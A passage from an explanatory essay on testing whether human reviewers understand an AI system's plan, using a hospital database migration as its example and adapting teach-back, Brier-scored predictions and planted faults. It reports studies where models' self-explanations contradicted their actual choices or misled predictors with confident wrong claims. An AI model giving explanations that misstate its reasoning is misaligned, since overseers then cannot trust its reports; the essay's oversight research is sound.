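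Balepur and colleagues ran a small version of the first test. Two students answered 12 of the recall questions without seeing the code and got 38% right, where guessing would give 50%. With so few answers, the result is consistent with guessing, which is what the researchers wanted. They did not run this check on the questions about changes to the code, where it was needed more because those questions included the relevant code.

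Shen and Tamkin went through five versions of their quiz. They made sure that each question was of suitable difficulty and that people who did well on it tended to do well on the whole quiz. Screen recordings from a pilot showed participants scrolling between questions and working out one answer from the code in another, so the researchers spread the questions over several pages. These checks remove bad questions, but they don't show that a quiz tests more than recall, because a quiz made up entirely of recall questions could pass them all.

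Another useful check is whether people with high scores do better at work that requires understanding. After the quiz, Balepur and colleagues had students add features to their websites without the agent. Students with higher comprehension scores did better, even after the researchers controlled for the quality of the original website. A comparable test for plans would be whether high-scoring reviewers make better repairs when a migration goes wrong in a rehearsal.

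An AI system's plan has no human designers to serve as the third group. The nearest substitute is a pair of engineers who spend a day analysing the plan and running it on a test copy of the database. The AI system should not supply the answer key on its own. If it had detected the danger between steps 18 and 23, it would presumably have ordered them differently, so a reviewer who noticed the danger could be marked wrong under a key based on the system's account of the plan.

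No hospital will assemble three groups of people for every plan, but it could validate question templates on past plans and fill in the details each time, as in "Staff find at step [number] that the [records] are corrupt. Which copy can they still use?" In the programming study, an AI model filled in templates from each student's code. The researchers checked 40 of the resulting reasoning questions by hand and found that the answer marked as correct was right every time, although one question was about a different function from the one they had intended. Correct answers did not ensure that the questions would separate the two groups. The questions about changes failed to do so, even though an experienced web engineer had reviewed all the templates.

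## Having the reviewer explain the plan back

Any question about specific steps in a plan gives the reviewer a hint. When an examiner asks what would change if steps 18 and 23 swapped places, the reviewer learns that those two steps matter and may then notice a danger they had been about to approve. Asking the reviewer to explain the whole plan gives no such hint, and the examiner can listen for what the reviewer leaves out. Doctors and nurses check patients' understanding this way, using a method called teach-back that researchers have studied in several thousand patients.

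### How clinicians do it

A doctor interviewed for *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients* asked a man with diabetes, who was taking glipizide, to add a second drug, metformin. Three months later the man's blood sugar was still too high. He had taken the metformin faithfully but stopped the glipizide, because he thought the new drug was a replacement. If the doctor had asked him to say which medicines he would now be taking, the doctor would probably have caught the mistake during the visit.

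The routine, as Seely, Higgs and Nigh (2022), in *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, describe it, is a loop:

1. The clinician explains something.
2. The clinician asks the patient to repeat it in their own words, beginning with a remark such as "I want to make sure I explained correctly."
3. The clinician listens for gaps and mistakes.
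4. The clinician explains the missing part again, in a way that suits the patient better, and asks again.
5. The loop ends when the patient's account is right.

The remark in step 2 makes the clinician responsible for any gap, so that the patient feels less embarrassed. An ordinary consent conversation has no teach-back loop. In the comparison group's script in *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, the doctor asks what questions the patient has, answers them and asks for consent. The man with diabetes would have had no questions, because he didn't know he had misunderstood. An approval meeting that ends with "Any questions?" has the same weakness.

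### Measuring understanding and repairing it

Teach-back measures how well a patient has understood and corrects any misunderstanding. The correction spoils the measurement, because the clinician keeps explaining and checking until every patient gives the right answer.

*Teach-back*, a review by Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020), includes a small study by Press and colleagues of 42 hospital patients with asthma or chronic lung disease who were learning to use an inhaler. After one round of teach-back, 86% used it correctly, and after a second round, all of them did. That is good teaching, but the final result no longer distinguishes the patients who learned easily from those who copied the last demonstration.

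In the earlier invented example, 40 of 100 reviewers do not understand the plan. If teach-back helps 25 of them understand it and the other 15 learn only to repeat the correction, all 100 will give a correct account. The session is worth holding, because 85 reviewers now understand the plan instead of 60. But since everyone passes, the organisation knows no more about which reviewers understand it than it would from their signatures. It would learn more from the accounts they gave before anyone corrected them.

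Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, measured what patients still got wrong after teach-back. They compared 239 patients who left a Dutch emergency department in the usual way with 244 later patients whose nurse used teach-back after the doctor's explanation. A researcher then asked each patient about the diagnosis, treatment, follow-up appointments and the symptoms that should bring them back, and asked again by telephone two to four days later.

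| Patients with an incomplete answer | Usual discharge | With teach-back |
|---|---|---|
| On at least one topic, at once | 49.0% | 11.9% |
| On at least one topic, after 2–4 days | 53.1% | 34.1% |
| On symptoms to return for, at once | 41.3% | 8.1% |
| On symptoms to return for, after 2–4 days | 51.4% | 30.1% |

About one patient in eight gave an incomplete answer just after the nurse had finished. Within days the share had almost tripled, while the figure for the usual discharge hardly changed. Kandula and colleagues' study of people with diabetes, also in Talevski's review, found the same pattern. Teach-back improved recall immediately but made no difference after two weeks. Some of these patients had probably remembered little beyond the nurse's last sentence. Forgetting matters less for a reviewer who has the plan on the desk, but one who has only memorised a correction will have trouble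 applying it when something changes on the night.

Patients did worst on the symptoms that should prompt them to return to a doctor, which doctors had mentioned to only 63% of them. This topic is most like a plan's stopping conditions, since both concern things that may never happen. The study was not randomised, and both patients and staff knew that a researcher was present. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of a drop as large as that from 49% to 12%.

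### What the trials found

Two reviews compare teach-back and similar methods with other ways of improving consent. *Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent* (Glaser and colleagues, 2020) covers 52 studies of 60 interventions for patients about to have an operation or other procedure. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) covers 54 interventions for people asked to join medical research, all from randomised trials. The second review also pools some results into average effects, given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores vary.

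| Type of intervention | Glaser: how many improved comprehension | Nishimura: how many improved understanding | Nishimura: pooled effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written material or better forms | 6 of 14 | 9 of 22 | 1.73 |
| Audiovisual or multimedia | 15 of 27 | 5 of 16 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Interactive digital | 11 of 13 | no separate category | – |
| Longer discussion | no separate category | 3 of 6 | 0.53 |
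| Test and feedback, or teach-back | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | not pooled |

Glaser and colleagues conclude that interactive methods appear to work better, particularly those with feedback or teach-back. Conversation succeeded in three cases out of three and interactive software in 11 out of 13, which is too little evidence to rank conversation higher. These counts also don't measure how large the improvements were. Nearly half of the studies had a high risk of bias, and none had a low one. When Glaser and colleagues grouped the interventions differently, all eight that tested patients and gave feedback worked, and five of those eight were digital. Checking patients' understanding and correcting their mistakes may therefore matter more than having a person do it.

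Nishimura's review found a larger effect for better consent forms than for any kind of conversation. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since 13 of the 22 redesigned forms made no significant difference and several raised scores by only two or three points. The review's evidence on feedback is very thin. Two of the three tests had 24 and 32 participants, and their gains of about ten points could have been chance. The third divided 100 older volunteers into two groups. The group whose members repeated a quiz up to three times if they made any mistake scored 89%, against 69% for the other. An organisation whose reviewers keep misunderstanding plans should probably try clearer plans before paying for listeners, or at least at the same time.

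The largest trial in Glaser's teach-back group found a small effect. *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (Fink and colleagues, 2010) randomly assigned 575 patients at seven American veterans' hospitals to ordinary computer-based consent or to the same process with a prompt to repeat the information back. Comprehension averaged 71.4% with the prompt and 68.2% without it, so patients who had just repeated the key information to their doctor still missed more than a quarter of the marks on average.

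A smaller Finnish trial by Kesänen and colleagues did much better. Before back surgery, patients took a written test, received it back with corrections and discussed it with a nurse by telephone. They later scored 21.6 out of 27, against 15.4 for patients who had only routine education, and most of the gap remained after six months. Some of the gap may come from practice, because only one group had received a corrected test. But the nurse also knew from the written answers what each patient had got wrong before the conversation, and someone examining reviewers could easily do the same.

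Newer reviews are more cautious. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) covers nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. Parents measured out children's medicine more accurately after programmes that included teach-back, but most of these also used pictures, simpler leaflets or a demonstration. One trial isolated teach-back by adding it to visual-aid counselling about how much toothpaste to use, and there was no significant difference.

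Şenol and colleagues also cite a 2026 meta-analysis by Vick and colleagues, which covered adult patients and their caregivers. Teach-back had no consistent effect on knowledge, but it improved some health behaviours and self-efficacy, meaning people's confidence that they can do what they need to. The certainty of all this evidence was low or very low. Extra confidence is useful in itself for a patient who has to change a dressing at home, but it could do harm in a reviewer, because confidence without knowledge makes an unwarranted approval more likely.

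### Teach-back in everyday use

Talevski and colleagues report that teach-back was effective in 19 of 20 studies, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. They rated only four of the studies as strong, and the studies measured different outcomes, including knowledge, hospital readmissions and, in one case, happiness. They also count two results from a telephone helpline trial as improvements, though both had *p* values of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The trial's report, *A stepped wedge cluster randomised trial of nurse-delivered Teach-Back*, found no independent effect on the main outcome, which was whether callers felt they had enough information to manage their health.

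Clinicians also use the method less than they think. Seely and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which trainee hospital doctors believed they checked understanding by teach-back 60% of the time. They actually did so 2.5% of the time before training in the method and 53% afterwards. An organisation that asks its examiners whether they did the check could be misled just as badly, so it should keep a recording or written notes of what each reviewer said.

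The method takes little time in a clinic. In the Dutch emergency department, teach-back added an average of 1 minute 39 seconds (range 21 seconds to almost nine minutes) to a discharge conversation of 3 minutes 11 seconds. In Fink's trial it added 2.6 minutes, and the other two interventions in Glaser's teach-back group added 2.3 and 21 minutes. Explaining back took about half as long as the original explanation in the Dutch study, so at the same rate a plan that takes 40 minutes to present would need another 20 minutes from the reviewer and everyone listening. That is only a guess, because the ratio doesn't come from 40-step plans, and it leaves out the listeners' preparation, which would probably take more time.

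### A procedure for plans

None of these studies involved AI plans, so the following procedure is a proposal that adapts their methods. Two people listen, neither of whom commissioned the plan or wants it finished by a certain date. Before the session, each of them analyses the plan alone and writes down what a complete account must contain. They then merge their lists. Pharmacists in *Development and evaluation of pharmacist-provided teach-back medication counselling at hospital discharge* worked from a written checklist in a similar way, so that they didn't skip critical points. For the hospital plan the merged list could look like this:

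| Part of the account | What the reviewer must say |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The hospital moves its medication orders to a new database and gives up the old one |
| Order and reasons | Entries stop at step 12 so that no order gets left behind during the copying |
| State in between | From step 18 to step 23 the new system takes orders without checking for allergies |
| Way back | From step 18 new orders exist only in the new system, and step 31 deletes the old database |
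| Reason to stop | If the allergy copy fails, someone must close the new system to orders |
| Alternative | Copying the allergy records first closes the gap but keeps the wards on paper for longer |

The reviewer may keep the plan open, but has to explain it by describing what happens on one ward through the night. A reviewer who went through the plan's steps in order could pass by reading them aloud confidently. The listeners ask only neutral questions, such as "What happens then?", until the reviewer has finished.

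Each listener then scores every row before speaking to the other. They can use the scale from the Dutch study, where 1 means no understanding, 2 minimal, 3 partial and 4 complete. To pass, the reviewer needs a 4 from both listeners on the state in between and the way back, where a mistake could hurt a patient or be permanent, and at least a 3 from both on everything else. An average could hide gaps in understanding. Dutch patients who went home in the usual way averaged 3.72 out of 4, although half of them gave at least one incomplete answer.

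The choice of pass mark matters just as much, because it can greatly change the pass rate. In *The impact of nursing intervention based on teach-back method on self-management behavior*, 96% of the patients who received teach-back after heart-vessel surgery reached at least "basic" mastery of what they had been taught, but only 55% reached "full" mastery.

If the two scores for a row differ, the listeners ask the reviewer one more neutral question and score the row again. They should not average the scores, because a 4 and a 2 usually mean that one listener heard something the other missed, or filled in a gap from their own knowledge. Frequent disagreement about the same row suggests that the list describes it too vaguely.

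The first scores stay on record whatever happens next. A reviewer who fails gets an explanation of the missing part and may try again in a later session, because the Dutch patients' answers got worse so quickly. At the second attempt, a new listener asks about a changed version of the plan. If the reviewer fails again, a different one takes over. When several reviewers miss the same row, the plan goes back for rewriting.

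### A fluent account with a hole in it

Suppose a reviewer explains the hospital plan like this: "We freeze the old database so nothing changes while we copy. We move the orders first, because the wards can't wait long for those, and open the new system straight away. Then we move the allergy records, and once everything has arrived we delete the old database."

This account is true and in the right order, gives reasons, and doesn't borrow the plan's wording, so a listener without a list would very likely pass it. Both listeners have the list, and they notice that the account doesn't mention what the new system can't do between steps 18 and 23. One asks what a doctor on the ward would notice during the night. The reviewer answers that ordering would be on paper for a while and then work normally again. That answer is wrong, which shows that the reviewer hadn't just left out something obvious.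 Both listeners give the state in between a 1.

One of them points out only now that the allergy records arrive five steps after ordering opens. The reviewer sees the problem at once and says that a doctor could prescribe penicillin to an allergic patient without getting a warning. In a clinic, the loop would end here. But the reviewer has just heard most of that answer, so the final account is weak evidence that they did more than pay attention.

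So at the next session, the new listener changes the plan. The new system also uses patients' weights to check doses, and the plan copies the weights at step 27. A reviewer who understands why the allergy records matter will say that dose checks can't work until step 27, and will want the weights copied earlier too. One who has memorised the correction will talk about penicillin again. A reviewer who passes should then refuse to approve the plan as it stands, which is one of several differences between this check and the clinical one.

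### Where the clinical comparison fails

A patient going home has to follow instructions, so a correct account is one that matches what the nurse said. Matching isn't enough for a reviewer, who has to judge the plan and may repeat the AI system's explanation perfectly but still accept a bad plan. Surgical consent is a closer comparison because the patient can refuse, but researchers have mostly tested whether patients knew the risks. In Glaser's review, 85% of studies tested this, and only 31% tested whether patients knew the alternatives. The listeners should therefore also ask the reviewer for the best reason to reject the plan. A reviewer who can't think of one probably hasn't weighed the plan, and a good answer may raise something the listeners had missed.

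Patients and reviewers also have different motives. *Empowering patients through effective communication* (Mahmoodi, 2025) presents teach-back as a respectful way to confirm understanding, not as a test. That is honest in a clinic, where patients have good reason to reveal a misunderstanding about their own treatment. A reviewer whose failure would delay the migration has a reason to hide a misunderstanding, and can rehearse an explanation to do so. A listener who began with "I want to make sure I explained correctly" would mislead the reviewer about what depends on the answer.

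The most serious difference is in what the listener knows. The doctor who prescribed metformin knew that the man should be taking both drugs, so one sentence from the man would have revealed the error. There may be nobody who knows an AI system's plan that well. If both listeners have overlooked the gap between steps 18 and 23, it will not be on their list, and they will give a fluent explanation full marks. The hospital would then have three people vouching for a plan that none of them understood. The AI system can't take the listeners' place either, for the same reason that it should not write an answer key alone.

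Listeners who don't know the right answer can still catch some errors by asking about parts of an explanation that contradict each other, or reasons that don't lead to their conclusions. But they won't notice that an explanation leaves out something they have never thought of. Catching that takes a check that doesn't depend on what anyone present knows, such as a trial run of the plan on a copy of the database.

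## Having the reviewer predict what the plan will do

Someone who understands a plan can predict what it will do in a case it does not mention. In a prediction check, an examiner describes a situation, the reviewer predicts what will happen, and the examiner compares the prediction with the actual outcome. If the outcome comes from a trial run, nobody needs to know the right answer beforehand, and speaking fluently does not help the reviewer.

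### Three forms of prediction

In the easiest form, the examiner asks the reviewer to predict the next result. For example, the examiner says that step 12 of the hospital plan has finished normally and asks what a doctor will see when trying to enter an order in the old database.

A harder form changes a condition, for instance by supposing that the network fails halfway through step 23, and asks what happens then.

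The reviewer can also name an observation that would show the plan is failing. A difference in the number of allergy records between the two databases after the copying is a better answer than the more obvious "an error message at step 23", because a copy can lose records without producing an error. The examiner can test a proposed warning sign by rehearsing the copying twice, first with a deliberate fault and then without it, and checking that the sign appears only in the faulty run.

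Researchers have used the first two forms to test whether people understand AI models. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls them forward simulation and counterfactual simulation. In its version of the counterfactual test, people say what would have to change for the model to give a desired output. In the hospital example, the examiner could ask what would have to change for the new system to warn about penicillin at step 20. A reviewer who answers that the allergy records must already be in the new system by then has also identified how to repair the plan.

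### How to run the check

None of the studies below tested people who approve plans, so this procedure adapts their methods:

1. The examiner chooses about ten situations and writes a statement about each that will turn out true or false.
2. The examiner removes the plan's own forecasts from the reviewer's copy. If the plan promises that no orders will be lost, the reviewer can simply repeat the promise.
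3. The reviewer gives each statement a probability and a one-sentence reason, without seeing anyone else's answers or the AI system's explanation.
4. The hospital obtains the true outcomes from a simulation, a trial run or the execution of the plan.
5. The examiner scores the probabilities and asks whether the reviewer finds the predicted outcomes acceptable, since a correct prediction doesn't make the plan a good one.

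The statements should cover only details that the plan determines. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model's explanation that its news summaries include the key event. A reader can infer that the model's summary of an article on the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but cannot predict the wording. Similarly, a reviewer can predict whether orders will go missing at step 18, but not how many seconds the step will take.

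People may also disagree about whether a question has a predictable answer. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), annotators saw an explanation that compared two lifespans and had to judge whether it revealed how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some thought it did, because the same comparison would apply, but others thought it didn't, because it gave neither animal's lifespan. The researchers then told annotators to predict an answer only where the explanation logically implied one. An examiner can have a colleague check that the plan and the facts the reviewer has are enough to tell whether each statement is true or false.

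### Scoring the probabilities

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from the outcome. If the reviewer gives a statement the probability *p*, the score is (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the statement turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible. The examiner averages the scores over all the statements.

Suppose that one reviewer has traced the hospital plan and another has skimmed it. The table gives each probability with its score in brackets.

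| Statement | Outcome | Traced the plan | Skimmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At step 20 the new system accepts a penicillin order for an allergic patient without a warning | True | 0.9 (0.01) | 0.2 (0.64) |
| At step 14 a doctor can still enter an order in the old database | False | 0.1 (0.01) | 0.3 (0.09) |
| At step 25 the new system warns about a new penicillin order for that patient | True | 0.9 (0.01) | 0.9 (0.01) |
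| If the copying at step 23 fails halfway, the new system closes itself to orders | False | 0.2 (0.04) | 0.6 (0.36) |
| Average score | | 0.02 | 0.28 |

A reviewer who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 on every statement. The skimmer does slightly worse, because the scoring rule penalizes confident errors more than answers of 0.5.

The score also rewards honesty. If a reviewer believes that a statement has probability *q* but reports *p*, their expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on what they report, and it is zero when they report what they believe. A reviewer who is 70% sure expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1.

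As with the scores for an explanation, the average is not enough. A reviewer who scores 0.01 on 19 statements and 0.64 on the penicillin order averages about 0.04, which looks excellent. A separate limit of 0.09 for the most serious statements would require the reviewer to give what actually happens a probability of at least 0.7.

### Early experiments with simple models

The first careful experiments used small models that sorted texts or estimated prices, so as evidence about AI they are now mainly of historical interest, but their designs are still useful.

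In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested how well 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics could predict the outputs of two models. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output for an edited version of a case, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

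The students gave 2,166 answers. Before seeing explanations, they predicted the model's output correctly about 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on incomes. Only two of the five explanation methods clearly improved accuracy, each in only one kind of test. A method called LIME, which lists the most influential inputs with their weights, raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points. Showing students the most similar known example raised it by almost 10 points on edited cases. The experiment was small, so it may have missed other real gains. Students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, and Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions.

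They selected the cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right. Otherwise a student could have done well by giving the correct answer and assuming the model would too. Similarly, a reviewer who has not read the hospital plan but assumes it is competent will predict that every order arrives and every warning appears, and will be right except where the plan is dangerous. The statements therefore need to include cases where the plan does something a sensible person would not expect.

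People can predict a model well and still fail to notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. In the first experiment, the model used either two or eight features of each apartment, and only some people saw its formula. Everyone first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately.

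The test ended with two odd apartments, including an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model greatly overvalued it because each bathroom added $350,000 to its estimate. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't, probably because the formula gave them too much to take in. The second experiment found the same difference. In the fourth, the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual.

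In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who were shown its formula corrected its errors better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. The researchers suggest only that estimating first may have helped, but this is a good reason to collect a reviewer's forecasts before the AI system explains its plan.

### Predicting language models and agents

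Language models are harder to predict, partly because people expect them to fail where a person would. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 19,000 examples of how people who saw a model get one question right or wrong judged where else it would succeed. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people's expectations did not match the models' abilities.

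In the most relevant recent experiment, reported in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. People predicted once without GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and once with it. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 5-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth count this as an improvement, but it amounts to 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and may be due to chance.

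Such a gap between confidence and accuracy would show up in a Brier score. Someone who is right 63% of the time and always gives their preferred answer a probability of 0.9 averages about 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 0.5. If they always said 0.65 instead, they would average about 0.23.

Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of question. When the second question only changed a word such as "all" to "some", people were right 82% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it. When it reversed an assumption behind the first question, they were right 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, which is worse than guessing. These questions are the most similar to asking a reviewer what happens when a condition changes. GPT-4's explanation often did not mention the condition that had changed.

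Other researchers use language models as the predictors, which allows much larger tests. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients whose records differed in one or two details. They divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

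The result ranged from 11% to 37%, so explanations from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, contrary to its explanation.

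*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a less favourable result on different tasks. The models' ordinary explanations did not help any of five predictor models. After training intended to improve them, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Neither result transfers directly to human reviewers. In Hong and Roth's study, a language model agreed with people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time.

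There is less evidence about agents. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found that first-time users generally did not know what to expect when they sent an agent a request. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people predicted the next five moves of a simple scripted agent on a grid after seeing three earlier runs and the start of the current one. Reviewers rarely see three runs of a new plan before deciding whether to approve it.

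A written plan should be easier to predict than a model, because the reviewer can read its steps. This holds only if the system executing the plan follows those steps. If an agent may improvise when a copying step fails, the reviewer also has to predict what the agent will do, and the experiments with GPT-4 give little reason to expect that reviewers can.

### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

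People can predict well without knowing why they are right. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. After practice with feedback, the participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher and described the rule they thought it followed.

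Accuracy averaged 85% for algorithms that followed a single familiar idea in the way people would apply it themselves, and 54% for the others, where guessing would give 50%. People who fully identified the rule were right 97.5% of the time. But 8% of all participants scored at least 80% even though their description of the rule matched it weakly or not at all. One woman put the post with fewer words first and scored 87%, although her algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Two others scored almost perfectly by ranking posts of certain ages lower, but the algorithm counted first-person pronouns.

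Their rules worked because they happened to agree with the algorithm on the posts in the test. In the hospital table, the statement about step 25 has the same weakness. The skimmer thinks the new system is fully working from step 18, the other reviewer knows that the allergy records arrive at step 23, and both correctly predict a warning at step 25. They would answer differently about step 20, because the allergy records have not arrived by then. Examiners should therefore first write down the likely misunderstandings, then choose situations in which each one leads to a different prediction from the correct account.

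An engineer who has done many migrations can also predict correctly what happens at step 14 without reading the plan, because they know that teams usually stop entries before copying. To measure this, the examiner can give the statements to a few engineers who haven't seen the plan and adapt the formula used by Mayne and colleagues. If those engineers have an average error of 0.20 and the reviewer has an average error of 0.05, the reviewer's error is 75% lower. If the reviewer also averages 0.20, the check provides no evidence that reading the plan helped.

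The one-sentence reasons are another safeguard, though someone has to judge them. They matter most for warning signs, since Popowski and colleagues point out that detecting errors often requires knowledge of a system's inner workings that isn't needed to predict its normal behaviour.

### Rare outcomes

A short check is a weak test of how well a reviewer predicts rare events. Suppose the copying at step 23 fails in 1% of runs. Twenty trial runs will contain no failure 82% of the time, and a reviewer who called failure impossible will then get a perfect score. Even over thousands of runs, that reviewer's average score would be only 0.0001 worse than that of a reviewer who predicted the correct 1%.

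Causing the rare event works better than waiting for it. The hospital can ask the reviewer what will happen if the connection fails halfway through step 23, then cut it at that point in a rehearsal. This tests whether the reviewer understands the consequences of a failure, but not whether they know how likely one is. The hospital has to learn the likelihood from records of past migrations.

Testing predictions of ordinary outcomes also takes a fair number of statements, because someone who guesses on ten true-or-false statements has about a 17% chance of getting at least seven right. Ten statements may be enough to find a serious misunderstanding, but they are too few to reliably rank two reviewers who both understand most of the plan.

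### Where the true outcomes come from

A simulator is convenient for questions about changed conditions. As *Simulation Intelligence* (2021) explains, each run represents one possible world, and researchers can study a what-if claim by changing a parameter and rerunning the simulation. But a simulator contains only what its builders thought to include. If they assumed that the new system always has the allergy records, the simulated order at step 20 will produce a warning even if the real order would not.

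For a database migration, a trial run on a copy is better, because the real software determines the result. The hospital could load both systems with invented patients, run the plan through step 20 and enter the penicillin order. The trial run would still not reproduce the effects of tired staff or a full night's traffic.

Predictions are useful even though a trial run would reveal the missing warning without one, because a trial run covers only the situations that someone chose to try, and on the night itself the reviewer may have to decide what to do in another one. Comparing the prediction with the trial run's result can also expose a faulty trial run. If a careful reviewer gives a probability of 0.9 that the warning will be missing, but it appears, the hospital should check whether the test copy already contained the allergy records before it marks the reviewer wrong.

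Many plans, such as a reorganisation of the nursing staff, can't be simulated or tried on a copy first. The reviewer's predictions can then be checked against true outcomes only when the plan is carried out, after it has been approved. Even then, predictions about conditions that didn't occur can't be scored. Approving the plan in stages helps if the early steps are reversible. In the migration, the hospital could approve the plan as far as step 17, the last point from which it can go back without losing orders, and compare the reviewer's predictions with the results before allowing step 18. Over time, scores from finished plans can also show whose predictions deserve trust, though a good record doesn't show that the reviewer has understood the next plan.

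An AI system could supply the missing outcomes in seconds, but its errors would carry over into the check, just as they would if it wrote the answer key. If the system wrongly answered that a warning appears at step 20, the reviewer who gave a 0.9 probability to the warning being missing would score 0.81 instead of 0.01, and the skimmer who gave it 0.2 would score 0.04 instead of 0.64. A different AI system might not share the error, but the hospital couldn't tell that from its answer alone. It is safer to have the AI system write a rehearsal script that an engineer can read, and let the databases produce the outcome.

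## Planting faults to see whether reviewers catch them

An examiner who plants an error in a plan knows one thing wrong with it without a simulator or a trial run. The examiner gives the altered plan to a reviewer in the usual way and records whether the reviewer notices the error. This is closer to the reviewer's real job than answering questions is, because reviewers are there to stop bad plans. Anthropic used this method on single commands, slipping a dangerous one into testers' sessions.

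### How to plant a fault

For the hospital's migration, the procedure could be:

1. An engineer copies the plan and changes one thing in the copy. A second engineer confirms that the change would do harm, if necessary by running it on a test database.
2. The reviewer receives the copy instead of the original, without knowing whether it contains a planted fault.
3. The reviewer approves or rejects the plan, and explains what would go wrong because of each fault they report.
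4. The first engineer immediately tells the reviewer about the planted fault and withdraws the copy.
5. The reviewer reads the original, which needs its own approval.

The hospital should tell reviewers that it sometimes plants faults, but not when. It should also leave many plans unchanged, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Some faults test understanding better than others. In their programming experiment, Oertel and colleagues planted faults such as a number that was off by one or a reversed condition. A reversed condition in the hospital plan might tell staff to stop the migration if both databases hold the same number of allergy records. A careful proofreader would notice this from that line alone. Moving the deletion of the old database from step 31 to just before step 23 is a better test. Every line still makes sense by itself, so to catch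 the fault the reviewer has to realise that step 23 copies the allergy records out of a database that no longer exists.

### What a catch rate proves

The catch rate is the share of planted faults that a reviewer finds. If a reviewer finds 8 out of 10, the catch rate is 80%, but the true rate, the share they would find in the long run, could be anywhere from about 44% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval). A reviewer whose true rate is 44% has only about a 2.5% chance of finding 8 or more, and one whose true rate is 97% has a similarly small chance of finding 8 or fewer.

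| Faults found | Catch rate | True rates compatible with it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 66% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

A hospital that gives each reviewer one planted fault a month would need more than eight years to test any one reviewer on 100 faults. It could reach 100 in ten months by combining the results of ten reviewers, but the combined result would describe the group and could hide a reviewer who catches almost nothing.

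The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. Suppose reviewers find 8 of 10 planted faults and 4 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, those 4 are about 80% of the real faults, so there were about 5 and one remains. If the true catch rate is only 44%, there were about 9 and about 5 remain. If real faults are harder to find than planted ones, more remain than these estimates suggest.

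A catch rate means little without the rate of false alarms, the share of sound plans that the reviewer rejects. Suppose one reviewer catches 80% of faulty plans and rejects 10% of sound ones, while another catches 90% and rejects 60%. Psychologists separate the ability to tell the two kinds of plan apart, called sensitivity, from the willingness to say that something is wrong, called the criterion:

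sensitivity *d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. The first reviewer has a sensitivity of 2.1 and a criterion of 0.2, and the second has 1.0 and −0.8. The second reviewer is therefore worse at telling bad plans from good ones, and catches more bad plans only because they object so often.

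### Faults in code that people wrote, generated or had never seen

Oertel and colleagues tested 35 students, academics and professional developers on three small Java programming tasks. The tasks were removing the last line break from a text, converting percentages to grades and calculating an invoice. Each person solved one task alone, solved another with an AI chatbot and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. They did not mention the later test of understanding, so that nobody would study the code more closely than usual.

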